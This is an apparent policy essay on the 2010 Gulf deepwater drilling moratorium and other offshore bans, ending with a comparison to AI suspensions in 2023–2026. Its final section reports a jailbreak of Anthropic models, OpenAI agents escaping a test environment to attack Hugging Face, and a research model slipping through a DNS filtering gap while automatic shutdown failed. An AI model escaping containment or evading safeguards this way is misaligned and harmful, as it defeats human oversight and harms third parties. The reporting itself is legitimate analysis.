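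Permits also took longer. Before the blowout, the median time to approve a new deepwater well was 20 days, according to GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2012). It rose to 68 days between October 2010 and May 2011 (based on only two permits), then fell to 32 days that summer (based on only eight). These later figures count only applications submitted and approved within the same period. They leave out applications still pending at the end, so the typical wait was probably longer than 68 days.

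### Rigs and oil output

Only two of the 33 rigs the ban stopped had left the Gulf by late August 2010. More left later, including one that the drilling contractor Ensco sent several thousand miles to French Guiana. There does not seem to be a reliable public count of how many rigs left or came back.

Counts of working rigs are more useful. Offshore's *Gulf of Mexico E&P activity rising slowly but surely* gives figures for drillships and for semisubmersibles, which are rigs that float on partly sunken hulls.

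| Date | Semisubmersibles | Drillships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2010, when the ban ended | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| End of February 2011 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| End of July 2011 | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| February 2012 | 15 | 9 | 24 |

The number of working rigs more than tripled in 16 months, but from a very low base. The government had counted 46 working deepwater rigs in April 2010, though it may have used a broader definition. Either way, the fleet seems to have recovered gradually, which fits the permit data.

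Oil output is a poor guide to how much drilling the ban stopped. Federal waters in the Gulf produced 570 million barrels in 2009 and 566 million in 2010, or about 1.55 million a day in 2010. Deepwater output reached a record that year, according to GAO, because the ban left existing wells running. Output dipped over the next few years, probably in part because companies had drilled fewer wells to replace declining ones, and then recovered.

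Gulf oil production reached 2.03 million barrels a day in October 2025, the second-highest monthly figure on record after August 2019, according to Bud's Offshore Energy's *Gulf of America production*. The same blog's *record production* calls 2025 a record year for Gulf oil. Abraham puts the net gain over 2024 at about 140,000 barrels a day and points out that such gains come from projects that take many years to develop.

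The ban did no lasting damage to the Gulf as an oil region. Output is high today, but that does not mean much drilling is under way. In early July 2026 the oilfield company Baker Hughes counted four active rigs in the deepwater Gulf, excluding any that were not drilling for most of the week.

### Was there a "de facto moratorium"?

The industry and its allies argued that Interior had ended the ban in name only. Scott Angelle, who had led the chants at the Lafayette rally, founded the Back to Work Coalition in December 2010. Its 12 trade and business groups, including the American Petroleum Institute and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, wanted faster approvals, clearer rules and more staff to deal with the backlog. Opponents of the delays called them the "permitorium".

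On 3 January 2011, Interior told 13 companies that they might be able to resume work on 16 wells without submitting revised plans for another environmental review. The companies still had to meet the new safety and containment rules, and the first of these wells did not get a permit for another eight weeks.

Bromwich answered that companies were sending in applications that did not meet the rules. He said BOEMRE would approve any that met them, including the requirement for proof of containment, according to Energy Voice's *SO WHO has applied to resume deepwater drilling*. Representative Edward Markey, who had defended Interior over the peer-review statement, also denied that there was a de facto moratorium.

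The dispute reached Judge Feldman through *Ensco v. Salazar*, which Ensco had originally filed against the July Directive. Ensco owned rigs rather than leases, but its customers had named those rigs in their applications, and some were paying it reduced rates while they waited. According to Ensco's law firm, Miller & Chevalier, Ensco's lawyer said in January 2011 that companies had submitted 13 applications for work the ban would have stopped and that BOEMRE had approved none.

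Feldman at first refused to set a deadline, but on 17 February he gave BOEMRE 30 days to decide five applications, and he later added three more. "Not acting at all is not a lawful option", he wrote, as quoted by Courthouse News. The law sets a 30-day limit for reviewing exploration plans but none for drilling permits, as Legal Planet's *Judge Feldman is still mad* (2011) pointed out. Feldman applied the limit for plans to permits, and noted that the government used to process permits within two weeks.

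House Natural Resources Committee Republicans' *Federal Court Orders Obama Administration to Act on Stalled Deepwater Drilling Permits* (2011) said the court had "once again struck down" the de facto moratorium. That was an exaggeration, because Feldman had only ordered BOEMRE to decide on permit applications, which it could have done by rejecting them all. The appeals court later put even this order on hold.

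In a final ruling on 10 May, Feldman found that BOEMRE had unlawfully delayed all nine applications at issue. The agency had already approved three, and he gave it 30 days to decide the other six. In *Ensco Offshore Co. v. Salazar* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2011), he wrote that the government had begun issuing permits "plainly because of this lawsuit".

The timing gives the judge some support, since Noble's permit came 11 days after his February order and its application was one of the nine. But a company had also demonstrated containment for the first time in mid-February, so either the lawsuit or the new equipment could explain the timing. The equipment seems the better explanation, because BOEMRE could equally have met a court deadline by denying the application. The lawsuit may still have made BOEMRE work faster.

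### Who was holding the applications?

Feldman's ruling lists when companies submitted each application and when BOEMRE returned it, so readers can check whether the regulator was simply leaving the applications unprocessed.

For example, Noble submitted an application for another well on 26 October 2010, and BOEMRE returned it eight days later. Noble resubmitted it on 11 November, and BOEMRE returned it after six days. Noble resubmitted it again on 1 February 2011, and BOEMRE returned it on 25 February. Noble had not resubmitted it by the time of the ruling. BOEMRE had the application for 38 of the 196 days between the first submission and the ruling.

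The other cases were less favorable to the regulator, BOEMRE, which took 86 days to return one application from Cobalt, an exploration company, and about 50 days to return two from Nexen, a Canadian oil company. But BOEMRE held the six undecided applications for only about a third of their combined time up to the ruling, counting from the end of the ban or from the first submission after it. The companies held them for the rest.

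That is good evidence for Bromwich's claim that many applications were incomplete. It does not fully clear BOEMRE, because a company might have held on to its application while it waited for containment equipment or tried to work out what the regulator wanted. Interior officials admitted to GAO that new requirements for exploration plans, which companies needed before they could get a permit, had confused both the industry and Interior's own reviewers. They thought both sides took about six months to learn how to estimate the largest possible spill.

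Ensco settled with the government on 8 June 2011. Interior agreed to act on specific applications within 30 days, and Feldman withdrew his injunction. ATP, an oil company that had joined the suit, asked for $402,132.50 in legal fees but got $4,227.45 in costs, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *ENSCO Offshore Company v. Salazar*.

House Republicans tried to make the deadline permanent. In May 2011 the House passed the Putting the Gulf of Mexico Back to Work Act, one of three offshore drilling bills it approved that month. The bill would have treated an application as approved if Interior did not decide on it within 60 days. The Senate did not pass the bill.

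"De facto moratorium" fairly describes the months from October to February, when companies could not get permits for the wells that the ban had stopped. The phrase is misleading if it means that Interior had secretly kept the old ban in place, because Salazar announced the containment condition on the day he lifted the ban, and companies that met it got permits. The phrase became less and less accurate after February, although permits for new wells remained scarce until the summer.

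### What became of the safety rules

The rules that Interior introduced in 2010 lasted much longer than the ban. A week after the ban ended, Feldman struck down the safety requirements in Interior's June notice, Law360's *ENSCO Offshore Company v. Salazar et al* reported. But Interior had already written parts of that notice into its new drilling safety rule, published in the Federal Register (2010) on 14 October. According to BSEE's permit page, updated in November 2026, that rule is still the basis for approving wells, and companies must show that they are prepared for a blowout. The containment notice itself has expired, according to BSEE's *NTL 2010-N10* (2010).

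Later administrations have repeatedly rewritten the more detailed rules on blowout preventers and well control. The Trump administration issued a version in 2019, and the Biden administration revised it in 2023. After Trump returned to office, BSEE (2025) listed the 2023 rule for revision, citing orders from the president and the interior secretary to promote American energy. It published a proposal, *Revisions to the 2023 Blowout Preventer Systems and Well Control Rule*, in February 2026 and took comments until 25 March, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Tracker*.

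In July 2026 Interior also merged the two bureaus that oversee offshore drilling. Democrats and environmentalists objected that this reversed a key reform made after the blowout (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The following month Interior proposed looser rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic (Schuler, 2026, *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*). The industry may yet get many of the safety rules weakened, but it has waited more than 15 years longer for this than it did for the ban to end.

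## Theories of disaster politics and other US drilling bans

The deepwater moratorium lasted 137 days, but the federal government has not sold a new lease off California since 1984. Political scientists have several theories about why some restrictions last so much longer than others. Three of the best known are Thomas Birkland's on disasters, Mancur Olson's on small groups, and James Q. Wilson's on who gains and who loses from a policy. They predict fairly well who fought the 2010 ban, but not how little those opponents achieved. The contrast with California probably has a simpler explanation, which is that the moratorium stopped people who were already at work, while the leasing bans mostly prevented work that nobody had started.

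### Birkland on sudden disasters

Birkland set out his theory of focusing events in *After Disaster* (1997). A focusing event is sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or suggestive of worse harm to come. The harm must fall on a particular place or group, and the public must learn of it at about the same time as officials. The timing matters because an industry that hears of a problem first can often keep it quiet. A later restatement, *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, describes how such events can mobilize people to fix the failures they reveal and open a "window of opportunity" for new policy.

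This theory predicts that people who want tighter rules will mobilize within weeks of a disaster and win most of what they get while the public is still paying attention, and that anything left unfinished after that will probably fail.

The first months after the blowout fit the idea that political action depends on public attention. Salazar imposed the ban 38 days after the blowout, while oil was still flowing. The House passed its spill bill on 30 July, after BP had capped the well and public interest had begun to fade, and the Senate never voted on it. But fading attention can't fully explain the Senate's failure to vote, because Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska.

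The theory explains the end of the ban less well. Google searches for offshore drilling had fallen back by July, yet the ban stayed in force until October. Salazar did not need public attention to maintain it, because an order with an end date stays in force until that date unless someone cancels it.

It also doesn't explain why the largest protests came from the ban's opponents. For Louisiana, the ban itself seems to have been a focusing event, because it was sudden, rare and harmful to a particular place. But a theory that can explain mobilization on either side doesn't predict much about which side will win.

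### Olson on small groups

The economist Olson asked why people with a shared interest so often fail to act on it. *Collective action* (Olson, 2008), a dictionary entry on his theory, starts from the fact that everyone in a large group gains from a successful campaign, including those who did nothing to help. Each person is therefore tempted to let others do the work. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) concludes that unless the group is small, or something forces or rewards participation, "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests".

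A simple version of the reasoning uses three quantities. Let V be the value of a policy change to the whole group, F the fraction of it that goes to one member, and C the cost of the campaign. That member will pay for the whole campaign alone if:

F × V > C

Suppose that ending a drilling ban early is worth a total of $100 million to 40 companies, and that the largest would gain $10 million of this. That company would pay for a $1 million lawsuit even if the other 39 contributed nothing. Now suppose that keeping the ban is worth a total of $1 billion to 300 million Americans, because it makes another spill less likely. Their combined stake is ten times as large, but each of them gains only about $3.33, so none of them would hire a lawyer to defend the ban.

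Olson would therefore expect the companies to organize quickly, persist after everyone else has lost interest, and often get their way. They sued ten days after the May Directive and were still fighting over permits the following spring.

The rally in Lafayette also fits Olson's theory that large groups can act if they offer "selective incentives", rewards that go only to people who take part. The free T-shirts were a small example, and time off work was a better one.

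In 2010 the oil companies left the suing to the boat companies, which is the reverse of what Olson's theory predicts. He expected an "exploitation of the great by the small", in which the member with the most to gain pays for the campaign and smaller members benefit for free. The reversal makes sense if C includes a leaseholder's fear of annoying its regulator, and given that the boat companies could never make up their lost income, but it would have been hard to predict from the theory.

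The political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Taken literally, the thesis is too strong, because five environmental groups joined the lawsuit on Interior's side even though the benefits of a cleaner Gulf were spread across many people. These groups already had staff and lawyers before the blowout, so they did not have to organize from nothing.

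The theory is weakest at explaining the outcome. The ban's opponents were better organized than its supporters and had more at stake per person, but they probably ended the ban a month sooner at most. Organizing gets a group heard, but officials may still refuse for their own reasons.

### Wilson on who pays and who benefits

Wilson, a political scientist, sorted policies in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many.

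| Costs fall on | Benefits go to | Wilson's name for the politics | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Many | Majoritarian | Social Security pensions |
| Many | Few | Client | Rules that protected airlines from competition |
| Few | Few | Interest-group | Labor law, with employers against unions |
| Few | Many | Entrepreneurial | Car safety standards |

The drilling ban belongs mostly in the last row. Suppliers and rig workers bore the cost, while everyone who might suffer from a second spill got some of the benefit. Wilson thought such policies needed an "entrepreneur" who speaks for the scattered beneficiaries and uses a scandal or crisis to put the industry on the defensive. Ralph Nader did this for car safety in the 1960s. After the crisis, the beneficiaries lose interest, and the officials who run the policy deal mostly with the industry they regulate.

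In 2010 Salazar could impose the ban without a policy entrepreneur in Congress because he did not need a vote. He later needed such an advocate, but no senator was prepared to fight for the ban as hard as Mary Landrieu fought against it. After October the dispute moved to permits, where the regulator and the companies dealt with each other directly, much as Wilson would have expected. But the industry clearly did not take over its regulator, since BOEMRE kept returning incomplete applications and the new safety rules lasted for years.

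Some of the benefits were also less scattered than the scheme suggests. Fishermen and beach hotels had a lot to lose from another spill, especially in Florida, where the coast depends on tourism rather than oil.

Wilson's scheme therefore suggests that the politics of a drilling ban vary by place. A ban off Louisiana takes work from people who know they have lost it. Off Florida, an oil company loses only a lease it might have bought later, while hotel owners know what they are protecting. Olson would also expect the hotel owners to be better organized. Restrictions should then last longer off Florida than off Louisiana, and they generally have.

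### Santa Barbara, 1969

The closest precedent for the 2010 ban is the suspension that followed the Santa Barbara spill. On 28 January 1969, a Union Oil well blew out 5.5 miles from Santa Barbara, California. Workers capped it on 7 February with 13,000 barrels of drilling mud, but oil kept leaking through cracks in the seabed. About 100,000 barrels had escaped by December, according to NOAA's *Santa Barbara Well blowout; Santa Barbara, California*.

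The Santa Barbara oil spill was a focusing event in Birkland's sense. The three main television networks sent 50 reporters, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *Oil Spill Kicked Off Anti-Pollution Era*, and Union Oil's president said he was amazed at the publicity "for the loss of a few birds". The day after oil reached the shore, President Nixon announced a halt to drilling in federal waters off California. In his *Statement on Coastal Oil Pollution at Santa Barbara, California* (1969), he promised "far more stringent and effective regulations".

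The suspension stopped production as well as drilling, according to the California State Lands Commission's *Review of State Oil and Gas Development Controls* (1969), which made it broader than the one in 2010. It was also much shorter. The Consortium Library's *Santa Barbara Oil Spill* describes how Interior Secretary Walter Hickel lifted it on 1 April, after about eight weeks, and then let companies resume case by case once the government had reviewed each lease. At first he allowed drilling on five leases.

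Hickel was much less cautious than Salazar. He let drilling resume while oil was still leaking from the seabed, whereas Salazar waited until BP had killed its well. But after a general halt, both men approved drilling case by case and promised stricter rules.

California's State Lands Commission also stopped new drilling in state waters, even on existing leases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The environmental disaster that changed California* (2017). By July 1969 the commission was prepared to consider wells on those leases one at a time, if "unique circumstances" justified them. Here too, companies that already had leases got an exception within months.

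Legal Planet's *Commemorating a Major Environmental Disaster* (2019) calls the federal ban after the 1969 Santa Barbara spill "hastily-adopted" but credits the spill with a lasting effect on environmental law. Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act that December, and federal agencies have since had to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. As in 2010, the halt was brief and the new rules lasted many years longer.

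### Decades without leases

The much longer bans instead withheld the leases that companies need to drill in federal waters. From 1981, Congress used the Interior Department's annual budget to forbid it to spend money on leasing in certain areas. Congress renewed the restriction every year until it let the last one expire on 30 September 2008.

*Outer Continental Shelf Moratoria on Oil and Gas Development* (Hagerty, 2011) shows how the area under the ban varied. In 1984 the ban covered 54 million acres, including areas off California, in the North Atlantic and in the eastern Gulf. From 1986 to 1988 it covered only 8 million, all in the North Atlantic, and by 1990 it had grown to 84 million. Opponents of drilling had to win the argument again each year, and from 1986 to 1988 they failed to keep the ban on most of the area it had covered in 1984.

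Presidents could also close areas for longer under section 12(a) of the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, which lets them "withdraw" unleased waters. George H. W. Bush withdrew areas off California and Florida in 1990, and Bill Clinton extended the withdrawal to 2012. George W. Bush lifted most of it in July 2008, when oil was near its highest price ever.

The eastern Gulf stayed closed under a separate law. In 2006 Congress banned leasing within 125 miles of Florida in much of the eastern Gulf until June 2022, and in return opened 5.8 million acres elsewhere in the Gulf. It also offered companies that already held leases in the closed area credits against other payments to the government. Eighty-five leases qualified, for a total of just over $60 million. Only a few companies stood to lose something definite, and compensating them was inexpensive, while buying out the Gulf's deepwater suppliers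 in 2010 would have cost more.

During his first term Donald Trump, a strong supporter of drilling, extended the closure near Florida by ten years, to June 2032, and withdrew waters off Georgia and the Carolinas for the same period. The oil industry's influence alone would not easily explain these decisions, but they make more sense given that Trump needed Florida's votes.

Leasing did not resume off the Atlantic or Pacific coast after the bans expired. The last Atlantic lease sale took place in 1983 and the last Pacific one in 1984, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Five-Year Offshore Oil and Gas Leasing Program* (2025). Yet companies still produce oil from old federal leases off southern California, decades after the government stopped selling new ones there.

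### The decision of December 2010

Three weeks before the blowout, Salazar proposed opening more of the coast to offshore drilling. The Department of the Interior's *Secretary Salazar Announces Comprehensive Strategy for Offshore Oil and Gas Development* describes plans to develop the eastern Gulf more than 125 miles from Florida and to explore the middle and southern Atlantic coast.

On 1 December he dropped both ideas. The Department of the Interior's *Salazar Announces Revised OCS Leasing Program* (2010) ruled out lease sales in the eastern Gulf and the Atlantic through 2017. This was a real change of plan for the Atlantic, but for the eastern Gulf it mainly meant he would stop trying to reopen an area that Congress had already closed.

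A critical paper from the House Natural Resources Committee (2010) called this Obama's "latest and most restrictive" leasing plan. But the program Interior proposed a year later offered areas with more than 75% of the undiscovered, technically recoverable oil and gas in federal waters, according to the Department of the Interior's *Secretary Salazar Announces 2012-2017 Offshore Oil and Gas Development Program* (2011).

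This decision is probably the best comparison with the moratorium. Salazar made both decisions within 50 days of each other, after the same disaster and under the same president. He reopened the deepwater Gulf, where rigs were waiting, and closed areas where no oil company had a workforce. His stated reason was that he wanted his staff to concentrate on places where companies already held leases. The industry complained about the Atlantic, but it had no idle crews there to bring to a protest rally.

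The contrast is not perfect. To close the Atlantic, Salazar only had to leave it off a schedule, which is easier than ordering companies to stop. He also made new lease sales in the western and central Gulf wait about another year for environmental studies.

### The closed areas since 2025

In January 2025, just before leaving office, Joe Biden withdrew 625 million acres along the Pacific, Atlantic and Alaskan coasts from leasing, CBS News reported. Trump cancelled the withdrawals the same month. Judges have disagreed about the limits of a president's power to make or cancel such withdrawals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Scope of Offshore Energy Withdrawals* (2026). In 2019 a federal court in Alaska held that a president cannot undo an earlier president's withdrawal, but an appeals court later vacated the ruling. In October 2025 a court in Louisiana held that Biden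 had exceeded his authority by trying to close the areas indefinitely. By that reasoning, a withdrawal meant to bind later presidents is more vulnerable in court than one they can reverse.

In November 2025, the Trump administration published a draft leasing program for 2026 to 2031. It proposes 34 sales, compared with three in Biden's program for 2024 to 2029.

| Area | Proposal of November 2025 |
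|---|---|
| California | Six sales, starting in 2027 |
| Washington and Oregon | None |
| Atlantic | None |
| Eastern Gulf | Two sales, in 2029 and 2030, in part of the closed area |
| Western and central Gulf | Five sales, in addition to those Congress requires |
| Alaska | 21 sales |

The two eastern Gulf sales could go ahead only if Trump changed his own withdrawal, which runs to 2032. According to the *11th National Oil and Gas Leasing Program Development* from BOEM, the bureau that ran offshore leasing, Interior also left out a large part of the eastern Gulf. Local opposition is still strong. Georgetown Law's *Fault Lines in Offshore Energy Policy* cites a report that the Florida beach city of Destin had joined Okaloosa County in opposing drilling near a military training range. The governors of California, Oregon and Washington generally oppose leasing off their coasts, and most Atlantic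 governors asked Interior to exclude theirs.

Interior wanted the new program in place by October 2026, according to The American Oil & Gas Reporter's *Proposed Offshore Leasing Plan Has Expansive Scope* (2025). It was still preparing the program in April 2026, Vann (2026) noted in a report for Congress. BOEM announced an environmental study for lease sales off California, and Oil & Gas 360's *Trump Administration advances new California oil lease plans* (2026) reported further progress in July. Any leases that companies buy in those sales will be the first sold there in more than 40 years.

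A July 2025 law requires two lease sales a year through 2040 in the western and central Gulf, where the oil industry already operates. Congress is still debating leasing in other regions, and members have introduced at least 15 bills to create or extend leasing bans.

### How good is the pattern?

| Restriction | Time in force | What it stopped | Work under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Barbara suspension, 1969 | About 8 weeks | Federal drilling and production | Yes |
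| Congress's annual bans, 1981–2008 | 27 years | New leases in changing areas | Very little |
| Bush and Clinton withdrawals, 1990–2008 | 18 years | New leases off California, Florida and elsewhere | Very little |
| Eastern Gulf closure, from 2006 | 20 years so far | New leases near Florida | Very little |
| Deepwater moratorium, 2010 | 137 days | New deepwater wells | Yes, on 33 wells |
| December 2010 decision | Planned through 2017 | Lease sales in the Atlantic and eastern Gulf | Very little |
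| Biden withdrawals, 2025 | Under a month | New leases on three coasts | Very little |

The two restrictions that stopped existing work were both short, while most of the others lasted for years. The exception was Biden's, which interrupted hardly anyone but ended almost immediately because a new president wanted to reverse it.

There are only seven cases, and they are not independent, because Congress and two presidents closed some of the same waters in the same years, largely in response to the same voters. It is also unclear whether the 1969 suspension ended early, since Hickel may never have wanted a longer one.

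The bans also differ legally, which is why Hagerty left the 2010 suspensions out of her report on moratoria. Salazar never meant to stop drilling for 27 years, so his ban was shorter than the leasing bans partly because it had a different purpose. A fairer measure is the share of its planned term that each ban lasted. The Bush withdrawal, as Clinton extended it, lasted about 18 of its 22 years, or 82%, and the 2010 moratorium lasted 74% of its term. The share was only slightly higher for a leasing ban off the beaches of California and Florida than for a drilling ban where the oil industry is concentrated.

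Oil prices explain some of the timing. High prices in 2008 made the leasing bans hard to defend, and the 2010 drilling ban might have faced more national opposition if fuel had cost as much then. But high prices do not always make companies want new leases. In August 2026, after war with Iran had pushed oil to a four-year high, the government offered 81 million acres in the Gulf and received bids on about 0.4% of them, according to MarineLink's *81m Acres Opened in Gulf of America Lease Sale* (2026). Some closed areas may have stayed closed partly because few companies were eager to drill there.

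The Arctic is another difficulty, because Salazar kept the seas north of Alaska open to possible leasing in December 2010 even though they had far less industry than the Gulf. Alaska's government wanted drilling, and Florida's and California's mostly did not. Perhaps the wishes of the nearest state matter most, and existing jobs are one strong influence on them. The California sales would be a useful test, because the federal government wants to lease waters that already have some oil workers, against the state's wishes.

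## Short suspensions of AI systems compared with the drilling ban

Like the drilling moratorium, most suspensions of AI systems have stopped something that people were already using or building. The drilling case suggests that such suspensions should be short, and so far they have been. The longest in the table below lasted about ten weeks. But few ended because of pressure from industry. Usually they ended after the company changed its product or safeguards in roughly the way that a regulator, or the company itself, had required. A US order of June 2026 against two models from the AI company Anthropic is the closest case to what Salazar did in 2010, and also the hardest to judge.

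| Suspension | Who ordered it, and on what power | Trigger | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Data protection authority, under EU privacy law | A data leak and doubts about the use of personal data in training | ChatGPT for users in Italy | About four weeks |
| DeepSeek in South Korea, 2025 | Privacy regulator, by a recommendation the company accepted | Transfers of users' data abroad | New downloads of the app | About ten weeks |
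| Grok in Southeast Asia, January 2026 | Governments of Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, under rules on online content | Sexualised fake images of real people | Access to the chatbot | One to three weeks |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US Commerce Department, under export controls | A reported way around the safeguards | Use by foreign nationals, and in practice by everyone | 18 days |
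| OpenAI, summer 2026 | The company itself | A cyberattack by its own AI agents | Part of the training of its newest models | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | The company itself | A research model reached the internet | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | The company itself | Its models took unintended actions on real websites | Live internet access in internal tests | From October 2026 |

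### Italy, South Korea and the Grok blocks

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority used its powers under EU privacy law to order OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked Italian users, and in April the authority published its demands, including clearer privacy information, a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and an age check. Italy's deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, had called the order disproportionate, but OpenAI met most of the demands, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April. The authority gave OpenAI more time to introduce stronger age checks.

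South Korea's suspension was milder. In February 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek agreed to withdraw its chatbot from Korean app stores while it fixed its handling of personal data. People who already had the app could keep using it, so few of them had reason to complain. The app returned to the stores in late April with a revised privacy policy.

In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children. The Philippines followed within days. All three restored access after the company restricted image editing or promised further safeguards. They relied more on the company's promises than Italy did when it ended its suspension, and they could block Grok again if the company broke those promises.

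In all these countries, the regulator confronted a foreign company with few local employees. Users were annoyed, but no region's economy depended on the product, and most users could switch to another chatbot. Salazar would probably have faced much less opposition to the moratorium if no region's economy had depended on deepwater drilling.

### The US order of June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an order from the US government barring all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied in the United States and abroad, and it included Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 was on general release. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and only selected organizations could use it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details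 of the security concern.

The order took effect at once. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to a source close to the company quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). The company had no reliable way of checking its customers' nationality, so it cut off everybody, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) pointed out that the order did not require a general shutdown.

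The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. They could use it to extract information about weaknesses in software. Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking the model to read code and fix any flaws. The company said this had turned up a few minor, known weaknesses, which other companies' public models could find without a jailbreak. But a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

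It is hard for an outsider to say who was right, because the government gave so few reasons. Salazar's four-paragraph order in May 2010 also gave little explanation, but it cited a published safety report. The two orders had opposite weaknesses in scope. Salazar stopped every company's deepwater drilling after an accident at one, while the Commerce Department stopped one company's models over an ability that, according to Anthropic, its competitors' models also had. Reuters reported in *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026) that people who wanted more regulation of AI and people who wanted less both criticized the Commerce Department's order.

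Anthropic flew senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" two weeks later and allowed the company to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Access to Fable 5 returned the next day, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved organizations.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed, according to DW. Anthropic also added a filter that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos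 5*. Fable 5 passed blocked requests to an older model.

The order may have ended because of pressure or because Anthropic fixed the problem. The pressure was strong. Developers were eager to have the model back, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* described the trouble the suspension caused companies that relied on the models. Josh Kamdjou, who runs an email security company and was interviewed by Bloomberg Government, didn't think Mythos necessarily needed restricting yet, but accepted that models might one day be able to do much more serious harm.

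Anthropic fixed the specific fault in the Amazon report but did not make the model impossible to jailbreak, which it had said on the first day no company could currently do. The fix dealt with the government's worry if it was about that one technique, but if the worry was that people could get around the safeguards at all, the danger was still there on 30 June. The order had no published exit condition when it began, so there is no way to tell which problem Lutnick had needed solved.

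I suspect the fix and the pressure both mattered, and that the government would have held out longer without the fix. Lutnick's own account favors the fix. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. But an official who had given way to pressure would probably have written much the same.

### OpenAI stops its own training

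No regulator ordered OpenAI's pauses. In July 2026, agents running on its experimental models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser. The attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026).

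The company described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. It first stopped research in which its best models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then let that work resume one piece at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model earns rewards for good results. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while the company tried out its safeguards on smaller ones.

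OpenAI had a second reason for caution, because on 7 August it had decided that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI commits in it to "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but this commitment is voluntary, as Fortune (2026) pointed out in July. Under the framework, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI continued some Astra training under its strictest security rules and kept many other Astra tasks paused.

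The second pause followed an escape on 20 September. OpenAI had given a research model a search task with an offline copy of the web. The model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns web addresses into network locations, and used the gap to contact an outside chatbot. The monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

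IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that this time OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had, in the company's words, "validated that the gap is resolved" and done more red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break its own defenses). OpenAI dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. It seems to have stopped only the affected run at first and decided on the wider pause a few days later, so the full pause was probably shorter than 11 days.

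EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises the measures that remained afterwards, drawing on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI now trains its research models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. The company also abandoned the run that had escaped and planned a new one.

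The summer pause is a good reason not to assume that the danger was over once the company had met its condition. In August OpenAI wrote that it had designed its new network controls so that a single breach would not give a model unauthorized internet access. Five weeks later, a single gap gave a model that access. OpenAI had also told staff to pause a run if they could not dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes, but the September run went on for more than two hours. Nobody outside the company had checked the safeguards before most of the training resumed.

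On the other hand, OpenAI probably wasn't forced to end either pause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, describes lawmakers and technical experts pressing AI companies to slow down. President Trump was the main opponent of slowing down, saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" while it led China. OpenAI had commercial reasons to restart, but three days after announcing the September pause it held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. That decision suggests the company wasn't just trying to get back to business as quickly as possible.

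### Anthropic's own restrictions

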